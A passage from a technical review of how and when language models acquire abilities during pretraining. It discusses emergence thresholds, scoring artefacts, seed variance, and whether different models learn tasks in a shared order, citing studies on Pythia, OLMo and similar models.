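| SmolLM3 3B | 1.9T | 4.1T | 7.6T |
| Marin 8B | by 2.7T | by 2.7T | none |

In all seven series, D had turned negative by the first above-chance checkpoint. In the ten series that stayed below chance, D never turned negative permanently. But only OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Comma passed all six of the team's checks for a clean sequence, and the two OLMo models come from the same developer.

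The results for the other models are less clear. In OLMo 2 13B, control switched to the requested value, switched back, and then switched again by 839 billion tokens. In OLMo-7B-0424, D stayed around zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, well after the fitted date for above-chance choice. In SmolLM3, the closest example later regained much of its influence, and the two dates for above-chance choice differ by a factor of nearly two. Marin 8B had already passed both thresholds at its first public checkpoint, so its dates are left-censored and cannot establish the order.

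The strict accuracy test also explains part of the long delay between control and accuracy. In OLMo 2 7B, OLMo-7B-0424 and SmolLM3, the correct form became more probable than the copied one at the same checkpoint where control switched. Comparing the two probabilities would have shown the change then, without blocking attention. When the team instead fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, control did not come first, and both changes came within 20 steps.

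### What a single date leaves out

Before a capability arrives, a model close to learning it can score the same as one that has learned nothing. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models with replies to check excluded from the loss, then included them again. From the most advanced checkpoints, the models learned to reply to check with less than 1% of the tokens needed from scratch, or 3% to 8% counting a short restart phase. Across 207 runs on chess and other data, all starting with scores near the floor, the starting score correctly predicted which of two models would need less data to learn in only 53% of pairs. A measure based on progress on the rest of the data was correct in 85%.

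The date also leaves out how fast the score was rising and its final value. At a threshold of 0.50, skills A and B arrive only 20 billion tokens apart, but A has almost finished improving while B is only halfway.

A model can also lose an ability after acquiring it. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a small model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". It scored 94% on such items by step 925 but close to zero by step 3,500, when it favored the more common "he", although the training text still contained evidence for the original pattern. A first-crossing rule would record this as a skill learned early, and a binary search could miss the skill entirely. The smaller Pythia models show the same rise and fall.

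Li and Sreedhar sort skills by outcome, using smoothed scores. A skill that ends at 80% or more is "recovered", even if it was never lost. A skill that once reached 80% but ends lower is "displaced" if it ends at 60% or below and "partial" if it ends between 60% and 80%. A skill that never reached 80% is "never", and one whose score is still changing by 20 points or more at the end is "unstable".

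The date a capability arrives depends on the test as much as on the model. Yang and colleagues made a second version of their task, replacing words and endings with short codes. In this version, OLMo 2 7B chose the missing combination above chance at 143 billion tokens, a tenth of the earlier figure, and wrote it at 131 billion instead of 3.6 trillion. Control switched at 168 billion, so it no longer clearly came first. Combinations already shown in the prompt came last, at 815 billion.

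### Reporting more than one date

Dates are still useful because those for 91 tasks in several models fit in one table, while the curves would fill hundreds of plots. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* suggests using them to check whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule. Decisions also need a cutoff, which is why company safety policies contain thresholds. If a coding assistant is worth releasing only when it solves 80% of a team's tasks, the date that matters is when it reaches 80%. This is a good reason to base the threshold on the decision, but not to use 50% by default.

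When no decision determines the threshold, it is better to report dates at several thresholds than at one. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) reports the date at a threshold of 0.50 and an average over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. An average is better than a date at one arbitrary threshold, but it would hide the reversal between A and B, and A has no date to average at thresholds above 0.60. Marosi and Antal report dates for three levels separately and give a lower bound on the date for any level a model did not reach.

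A fuller report shows the whole curve, including any decline. It then gives the fitted floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope, with uncertainty intervals, followed by the dates at which the score crosses low, middle and high thresholds, each with the checkpoints on either side. If the run ended before the score leveled off, the ceiling is a guess, and so is the midpoint, which depends on it. A date beyond the end of the run is a forecast. For example, the curve for OLMo 2 13B puts exact generation at 8.4 trillion tokens, but the run stopped at 5 trillion. For skill A, with checkpoints every 10 billion tokens up to 1 trillion, the entry might read: "rises from 0 to 0.60; midpoint 32B tokens, slope 4 per tenfold increase; reaches 0.30 between 30B and 40B, 0.50 between 70B and 80B, and 0.55 between 120B and 130B; does not reach 0.80 by 1T; no later decline."

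## Deciding whether a sudden jump is real

An emergence time is the point in training when a score crosses a threshold, but it doesn't show whether the model changed suddenly at that point. Many published curves stay near chance for a long time and then climb steeply. The climb may reflect an abrupt change in the model, but a strict scoring rule, widely spaced measurements or a lucky seed can produce the same shape. Researchers have argued over these explanations since 2022, and the dispute has produced tests that work on any learning curve.

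### Abilities that only large models had

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. On a test of short addition and multiplication problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13B parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68B.

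Sudden jumps made forecasting look hopeless. Even with 175B parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540B parameters and no major change in design.

Each point on these curves is a separate finished model, and the points are far apart in size. The two largest GPT-3 models that outsiders could test in early 2023 had 6.7B and 175B weights, a 26-fold gap. Any improvement between those two sizes would look like a jump.

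Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their examples, that exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell at model sizes where the usual scores were still flat. But they didn't think scoring could fully explain the jumps, because abilities also appeared abruptly on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

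### The arithmetic of exact match

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a general explanation. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

exact match = p^L

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Average wrong tokens | Exact match | Chance of any success on 50 questions |
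|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | nearly 100% |

The model's largest gain in per-token accuracy, from 50% to 80%, adds only 11 points to exact match, while the next 15 points add 49. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with 50% per-token accuracy will usually get none of the 50 questions right and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They first counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each of the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems. The models improved smoothly with size by that measure. When the researchers added more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

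In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified by earlier work appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which mark each answer simply right or wrong. LaMDA's jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created jumps on purpose by requiring small image classifiers to get several answers right in a row. The classifiers improved smoothly on single images but seemed to gain an ability suddenly under this stricter score.

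The last experiment proves that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that scoring rules create all jumps, which Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because these two rules are also common ways to score a benchmark. The formula's independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model that gets the first digit of a sum right usually gets the others right, exact match will follow per-token accuracy more closely and the curve will bend less.

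A lenient score can also hide a real jump. If a model suddenly learns to carry when adding numbers, only the digits that depend on a carry improve. Averaging over all digits dilutes the change, just as average loss did in the earlier example of brackets and sums.

### A tipping point under continuous scores

If all-or-nothing scores caused the jumps, continuous scores should remove them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) checked this using training checkpoints in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B weights on 2.5T to 3T tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43B tokens. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

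Checkpoints of all three sizes scored about the same when their loss was the same, even if the small model had trained for longer than the large one to reach it. Scores rose from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese examination questions.

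Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option also began to rise only below the loss threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but this early improvement didn't show knowledge of the subject. For a four-option question, the score is:

Brier score = Σ (probability given to the option − 1 if it is correct, or 0 if it is wrong)²

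A model that gives every option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always gives A 70% and the others 10% each averages 1.02 if the correct answers are evenly spread. The second model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by losing its preference for A. In the experiment, the models did no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold. Some of LaMDA's smooth Brier curves may have a similar explanation.

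This is good evidence that rounding probabilities to right or wrong did not create the flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval. It does not address how errors compound over long answers, because Du and colleagues did not apply continuous scores to GSM8K, where that effect matters most. The threshold might also mark the point where the models learned to handle the test format, as happened with answer letters in an OLMo run. However, RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the beginning, which counts against this explanation.

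The curves also bend rather than jump, with scores climbing gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Loss falls slowly late in training, so late gains look steeper when plotted against loss than against tokens. The value 2.2 applies only to this training data and tokenizer.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch abruptly between ways of generalizing during pretraining. The switching remained when the score was the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Performance on ten common datasets stayed stable during pretraining, so general evaluation noise is an unlikely cause.

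### How a change in the odds looks like a jump

Most of these studies trained one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many small models at each size that differed only in their random seed. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

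As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score generally rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. To see why, suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over four model sizes. The average score then rises steadily too, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% once success becomes more likely than failure.

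| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model do worse than a smaller one. In either case, the researcher couldn't tell from the results that the odds had improved by the same amount at every step.

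Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the clusters were not an artefact of exact match. But they did find one abrupt change with size. No model with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer succeeded, and a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at that threshold. The minimum size for learning the task was therefore well below the size at which a typical run learned it.

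Testing this on large models would require pretraining each one many times. Zhao and colleagues instead took two finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs of the 0.5B model scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more. Above 20%, all runs scored around chance or better. The 1.5B model's runs did not split into two groups at 10%.

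The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so it didn't show the split. However, the models in the group near zero had failed to produce answers in the required format, so the split was mainly between models that could answer in that format and models that couldn't. All the runs also shared most of their starting weights, so they are an imperfect substitute for separate pretraining runs.

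### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

In a June 2026 study, Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same randomness in when abilities appear. They applied the binary search described earlier to ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. They tested one prompt at a time and counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability. The tasks were copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and naming the person who receives something in a sentence about Mary and John.

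Abilities appeared at different times in runs that differed only in their seed, and earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs at 160M and at 410M learned to copy. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. Since probability is a continuous score, the scoring rule did not cause the jump. However, these checkpoints are usually about 2.1B tokens apart, so the change between them could have been fairly gradual.

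To find out what had changed, the team moved attention patterns from one checkpoint to another. An attention pattern specifies how much each token draws on each earlier token.

1. Run the prompt through the first checkpoint that succeeds and record the pattern of every attention head.
2. Run the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, which fails, but force one head to use its later pattern. Leave all the weights as they were.
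3. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises, and repeat for every head.
4. Discard heads that only shift attention toward the first token, then force up to 16 of the most effective remaining heads at the same time.

This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, so the model showed the ability earlier than it would have in ordinary training. Forcing several heads worked better than forcing one. The copying task, for example, requires one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the text to copy. The earlier checkpoint could evidently use the right information once attention supplied it, but it hadn't yet learned where to attend.

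The heads were selected for raising this probability on this prompt, so some success was expected. In seven runs of the 410M model, the top 16 heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. In one run, the overlap was only 7%. Different prompts also became solvable at different times, so the score on a test with many prompts would rise more gradually than the curve for any single prompt.

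A second experiment gives stronger evidence that attention was slowing the models' learning. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the model had to work out a rule for updating a row of colored cells. With longer rows, the loss stayed flat for longer before it fell, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the team biased attention toward the correct cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. It's unclear whether attention also delays learning of more complex abilities, or learning in models with more than 1 billion parameters.

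Timing may also be less random for some skills. Howe found that copying jumped at the same checkpoint, at about 2.1B tokens, in five Pythia runs with the same batch size and context length. The previous checkpoint was at 1.07B, so the comparison could not detect differences of less than about a billion tokens. At 1.07B, the models could barely copy, but an attention head that attends to the previous token was already at about ten times its baseline strength. The jump in copying therefore followed internal progress that a copying test would have missed.

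### How abrupt skills add up to a smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how a model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns individual skills abruptly. The explanation assumes that a model either has a skill or doesn't, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the frequency with which text requires each skill follows a power law, so a few skills are needed constantly and many only rarely.

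If learning a skill lowers the loss on its own tokens from b to a, the average loss after n skills is:

average loss = a + (b − a) × Σ p_k, summed over all skills k > n

Here p_k, the share of tokens that need skill k, is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). For example, let α = 1 and b − a = 4, and suppose a skill that is four times rarer takes four times as long to learn. The table gives training time as a multiple of the time needed to learn the first skill. Excess loss is the part of the loss that learning more skills could still remove.

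| Skills learned | Training time | Drop from the latest skill | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.0243 | 0.231 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0061 | 0.119 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 0.0015 | 0.060 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 0.0004 | 0.030 |

As with the brackets and sums, the model learns each skill all at once, but each skill barely changes the average loss. The excess loss roughly halves each time training time quadruples, which is the smooth power law researchers find in practice.

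Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in a small network. They trained it on 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss followed a power law.

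The evidence from language models is weaker. When the team compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens require several skills. They also admit that assuming a smooth process might be simpler, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because there was only one run per size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps.

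Even if only some skills are discrete, the model is useful for interpreting benchmark curves. The score on a benchmark will jump if the skills it requires develop close together in training, and rise gradually if they develop far apart. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that the skills themselves developed smoothly.

### Splitting the loss to find hidden breakthroughs

To find sudden changes in a skill, researchers normally have to know which skill to test. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that searches for these changes without a list of skills. It splits the loss in two ways.

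The first split is by token, so that each token in a test text has its own loss curve. The second is by direction. Between two checkpoints, all the weights move at once, and this movement can be broken into separate directions, much as a diagonal walk can be broken into a northward and an eastward part. For each token and direction:

change in loss ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved + a correction for curvature

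The method starts with the directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature and keeps those along which the average loss falls over the run. It then groups tokens whose losses change similarly along the same direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a model with 9M weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but didn't isolate carrying. Only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. About 36% of the POLCA groups also had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had leveled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

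The method also found grammatical groups in a 40M model trained on Wikipedia, such as places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The team labeled these groups partly by hand. Comparing the best groups also somewhat favors POLCA, which regroups the tokens for every direction and so has more chances to produce a very pure group.

A breakthrough that POLCA finds along one direction may not be a sudden change in what the model can do. The total loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth because changes along other directions evened it out. So POLCA is better suited to finding candidate skills than to proving that a model learned them suddenly. It also requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the team has so far applied it only to small models.

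### Testing a jump

Suppose exact match on ten-token answers rises from 2% to 45% between two checkpoints. The following five checks are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

**Changing the metric.** Rescoring the saved answers by the number of wrong tokens and measuring the log-probability margin can show whether exact match created the jump. If these scores rise steadily before, during and after the jump, it probably did. Exact match may also exaggerate a real improvement. Under the independence formula, 2% and 45% correspond to per-token accuracies of 68% and 92%, so the model improved a great deal between these checkpoints, but less than exact match suggests. If the margin jumps too, the scoring rule isn't the main cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends changing the prompt and removing any worked examples. A jump that appears with only one prompt layout may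 mean that the model has learned the layout.

Testing more checkpoints between the two on either side of a jump can show whether it was sudden. If the developers didn't save any there, researchers can restart training from the earlier checkpoint, with the saved optimizer state and the same data, and save more often. If the rise spreads over many of the new checkpoints, it looked sudden because the original ones were too far apart. If it still falls between two neighboring checkpoints, researchers can report the number of training tokens between them as an upper limit on how long the change took. If the score soon drops back, the model may be switching between behaviors, or one checkpoint may be unusual.

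**Plotting the margin for each question** can show what lies behind a jump in the average. Smooth curves that cross zero at about the same time suggest a threshold effect. Sharp jumps at the same time suggest a shared skill, though a change in the data or the answer format could also cause them. Sharp jumps at different times mean that the model learns individual questions abruptly, even if the average looks smooth. The average can also look flat while opposite trends in two groups of questions partly cancel out, then rise once both groups are improving. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and compared models of increasing size. Performance on hard questions first got worse and then better, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again.

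**It helps to repeat the run with other seeds.** If all the runs jump at about the same time, the training setup probably determines the timing. If they jump at different times, it is better to report the range than to average the curves, since averaging would turn several sharp rises into one gentle slope. If some runs succeed and others never do, it is best to report the share that succeeded and each group's scores separately. Three runs are too few to rule out such a split. If each run has a 50% chance of success, all three will have the same outcome 25% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ten runs.

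Researchers can **intervene on the mechanism** by moving the suspected component, such as a set of attention patterns, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They should choose the component using one set of prompts, test it on another, and compare it with randomly chosen components. If only the suspected component makes the ability appear in the earlier checkpoint, it was a missing part, and that checkpoint already had most of the rest. If random components work equally well, the result provides no specific evidence about the mechanism. If nothing works, the ability may depend on several parts that have to change together, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong part, so a failed transplant is not evidence that the model learned the ability gradually.

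## Comparing the order in which models learn

Two models can learn the same tasks in the same order even if they learn them at different times. If most models shared one order, researchers could tell from a few early tests whether a new model was learning on schedule. They have looked for a shared order in the words that models learn to predict and in the tasks they learn to do. The evidence is stronger for words, because researchers can compare the probability of every word at every checkpoint without choosing a threshold.

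### From common words to context

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens. An n-gram model, one of the oldest kinds of language model, predicts the next word by counting:

p(next word | last n − 1 words) = count(those words followed by the next word) / count(those words)

A unigram model (n = 1) ignores the context and assigns each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, so after "The capital of France is" it would predict "the". A bigram model uses only "is" and might predict "a". A 5-gram model uses "capital of France is" and would probably predict "Paris".

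As they train, neural language models seem to resemble n-gram models of increasing order. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five 124M-parameter models on English web text, each with its own seed and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured the loss on a million tokens of unseen text. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", commas or periods. The models' predictions were closest to a unigram model's at around step 1,000 (33M tokens), and closest to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models later, in that order.

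Chang and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to the loss on each of the million tokens and took two measures from it:

- **Age of acquisition**: the halfway point that Chang and Bergen used to date words, here applied to a single token's curve.
- **Forgettability**: the total of all the rises in the curve, each measured from a low point to the next peak.

For example, random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits. If the curve for one token falls to 6 bits, climbs back to 9 and ends at 4, the model acquired that token when the curve first fell below 9.8 bits, and the token's forgettability is 3 bits.

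The models learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less. They were also less likely to forget tokens that usually follow the four tokens before them. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Each run shuffled the data differently, so particular batches cannot explain the rises and falls that the runs share. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

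The age of acquisition can mislead, though, because it is a relative threshold. Some tokens got very early dates because the models never learned them. Of 122 tokens with both very early dates and very low 5-gram probabilities, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%.

### The same phases in different architectures

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended this comparison to more than 1,400 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters and GPT-2 models trained on different text. They also trained small transformer, RWKV and Mamba models on identical batches. RWKV is a recurrent network, and Mamba carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention.

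They then tried to predict the probability each checkpoint gave to a word from three simple properties: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. All the models went through the same phases. The influence of frequency rose sharply, then fell as the influence of 5-gram probability grew, and then both changed more slowly. From step 80 onward, the predictions of the three small architectures correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, while larger GPT-2 models generally entered them later.

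The three properties explained the most variation in the models' predictions (86% to 98%, depending on the model) when frequency had its greatest influence and the models could do very little. The fit then declined, most of all for the largest Pythia models, though it stayed above 50%. During this decline, those models were already ahead on standard benchmarks, so the three properties probably miss much of what benchmarks test. The correlation also doesn't show that the models count phrases internally. A model that understood a text well would also give common phrases a high probability, because they are likely to occur.

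### Seeds that agree, disagree and partly agree again

Following the same phases does not mean that models end up making the same predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five PolyPythias seeds at each of five sizes. For each context, they measured how far apart two models' predictions p and q were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical:

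KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × ln(p(token) / q(token)), summed over the vocabulary

| Steps | Tokens | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | up to 34M | All tokens about equally likely | Barely changes |
| 16–256 | 34M–0.5B | Word frequencies | Rises sharply |
| 256–2,000 | 0.5B–4.2B | Context starts to matter | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 onward | 4.2B–300B | More use of distant context | Rises slowly in larger models |

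The loss fell throughout, so the models' predictions were diverging while all the models improved. For example, suppose "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next. At first, two models both give each word 5%, for an average loss of 3.0. Later, one gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 10%, and the other does the reverse. Each model's average loss has fallen to 1.6, but they now rank the two words in opposite orders.

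The smallest models never converged again and ended about as far apart as they had started. Agreement was highest on frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, agreement between seeds was lower at the end of training than before it began. The same broad pattern appeared on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The steps at which the phases change are less certain. Pythia's learning rate was still rising during the early phases, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this may have affected the results.

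The largest of these models had only 410M weights. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* (2026) reports that variants of a 1.7B model also grew more similar during training, even when they differed in data as well as seed.

### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026) studies whether language models gain abilities in a shared order. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn simple tasks before the tasks that combine them, that different models learn tasks in a similar order, and that tasks a model represents similarly have similar learning curves.

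The team wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, all scored by exact match. One simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and another is to put a letter in capitals. The composite task that combines them is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". The team tested nine models: three sizes of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 7B, Amber, Crystal and three sizes of Pythia. They used about 20 checkpoints of each, taken within the first trillion tokens of training.

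The models first learned copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. They next learned switching between uppercase and lowercase, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multistep arithmetic and most of the composite tasks last, if at all.

To compare two models, the team ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the average correlation was 0.81, and individual pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. This average covers 45 pairs, which requires ten models, but the list of models includes only nine. The missing one is Pythia 2.8B, which appears in the table of correlations.

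The paper reports that 54 of 76 composite tasks (71%) emerged no earlier than either of their components. Another 19 emerged before one component and three before both. The exact rate is uncertain because the paper lists only 38 tasks, so the 76 can't all be different. If 71% is about right, it is well above the third expected if a composite and its two components arrived in random order. But the rule counts ties as successes, and ties should be common because 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens are about 50B tokens apart.

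Composites can also come late because errors in the components compound, even when a model combines the components perfectly. Suppose such a model gets each of two components right 85% of the time, independently. It will then get the composite right about 72% of the time. At a threshold of 80%, it counts as having learned both components but not the composite.

The exceptions may come from the test questions. All three composites that models learned before both components involve finding a first letter. In the paper's examples, the simple version of this task gives the model a whole sentence, while the composite versions give it a single word, which may be easier.

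### How the threshold changes the result

The agreement between models depends heavily on how the team defined emergence. This comparison used the nine listed models, or 36 pairs:

| A task has emerged when the model reaches | Average agreement | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
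| 50% of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The team blames the relative thresholds, which a weak model can meet early while still bad at the task. In this view, a model reaches a fixed threshold when it can carry out the task, perhaps because a circuit for it has formed. Models would then share the order in which these computations start to work.

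A less interesting explanation is that a fixed threshold partly ranks tasks by difficulty. In the invented example below, a model improves on four tasks over the same period. The curves have the slope of 4 used earlier for skills A and B and differ only in where they level off.

| Task | Final accuracy | Reaches 50% accuracy | Reaches half its own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 100B tokens | 100B |
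| Plurals | 80% | 134B | 100B |
| Translation | 60% | 253B | 100B |
| Spelling backwards | 40% | never | 100B |

The fixed threshold puts the four tasks in a clear order, even though they all started and finished improving at the same time. A second model that learned every task at half the speed would produce the same order, so the two models would agree perfectly. With the relative threshold, all four tasks tie, so any noise in the scores would order them randomly and the models would agree poorly.

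Several details of the study fit this explanation. OLMo 2 1B agreed more closely with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), a model of similar size from another developer, than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72), as would be expected if the same tasks are hard for models of similar strength. Because the study gives every unlearned task the same placeholder date, two models that fail the same tasks also appear to agree on when they learn them.

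The 50% threshold is also unreliable for the true-or-false logic tasks, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. Three of these tasks have only 12 questions each, so a model that guesses has a 39% chance of scoring above half on any one of them at a given checkpoint. The 80% threshold largely avoids this problem.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the agreement, because 34 of the 36 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict when the threshold was half of each model's own best score. It would help to repeat the comparison using only tasks that every model eventually gets right more than 90% of the time. Absolute and relative thresholds are nearly the same for those tasks, so any agreement would have to come from timing. Until then, the 0.81 figure is good evidence that the same tasks are hard for different models, but weaker evidence that the models learn them in the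 same order.

### Reconstructing a learning curve from other tasks

The third part of the hypothesis links learning curves to what happens inside the model. For each task, the team gave a model prompts with worked examples and recorded its internal activations just before it answered. The average over the prompts it answered correctly is the task's vector. The team then left out one composite task at a time and reconstructed its curve from the others:

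1. Measure how close the missing task's vector is to the vector of every other task.
2. Use a regression to turn these similarities into weights.
3. Add up the other tasks' curves with those weights.

Over 26 composite tasks, the reconstructed curves matched the shape of the real ones well, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. For OLMo 2 7B, R² was 0.99 for translating French into English capitals but only 0.51 for English into French capitals.

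When the reconstruction used only the simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 points. Knowing how a model learns the components therefore isn't enough to predict how well it will do on the combination. R² hardly changed for some models, because here it measures only whether two curves rise and fall together, and nearly any two rising curves do. A better test would check whether the method is more accurate than a plain average of the other tasks' curves.

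The method also can't forecast an ability that a model doesn't have yet. It needs correct answers to make the missing task's vector, so some checkpoint must already be able to do the task. A team could still use the method to fill in the curve for a test it forgot to run.

### Grammar, facts and mathematics

Earlier work that Chang and colleagues review found that models learn grammar early, and factual knowledge and reasoning later and less reliably. Recent results mostly agree, but it is hard to compare when models learn each of these because each has its own test.

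*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* measured when models start to prefer the right form of a word, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia, this preference began by about 100M tokens and leveled off between 1B and 10B, with the right form roughly 30 times as probable as the wrong one. To estimate when models learn meaning, the study compared each word's internal vector with its final version. In Pythia, these vectors began to settle well after 1B tokens and leveled off after 100B. In Olmo 3, they leveled off at about 2T.

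The study concludes that models master word forms before meanings. But its measure of meaning compares the model with its own final state, so the result depends on how long the run lasts. The vectors leveled off about a third of the way through each run, though Pythia trained on 300B tokens and Olmo 3 on about 6T. It seems unlikely that Olmo 3 needed 20 times as much text to learn what words mean. The vectors may keep moving as long as training continues at a substantial learning rate.

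Language models learn some grammatical rules earlier than others. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how well a model's internal activations separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for five kinds of rule. The activations separated correct from incorrect irregular past participles early in training. Separation improved gradually for agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these books", and stayed close to chance on one of two tests of subject-verb agreement.

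There is less evidence on when models learn facts, because only two of the 91 tasks test world knowledge directly. These tasks cover the capitals and currencies of countries, and models usually passed them after the tests of word forms. A test of this kind averages results over nearly 200 facts. Since models learn frequent words and phrases first, they probably learn the capital of France long before that of a small island state. The point in training at which a model passes the capitals test would then depend mostly on how many obscure countries are on the list.

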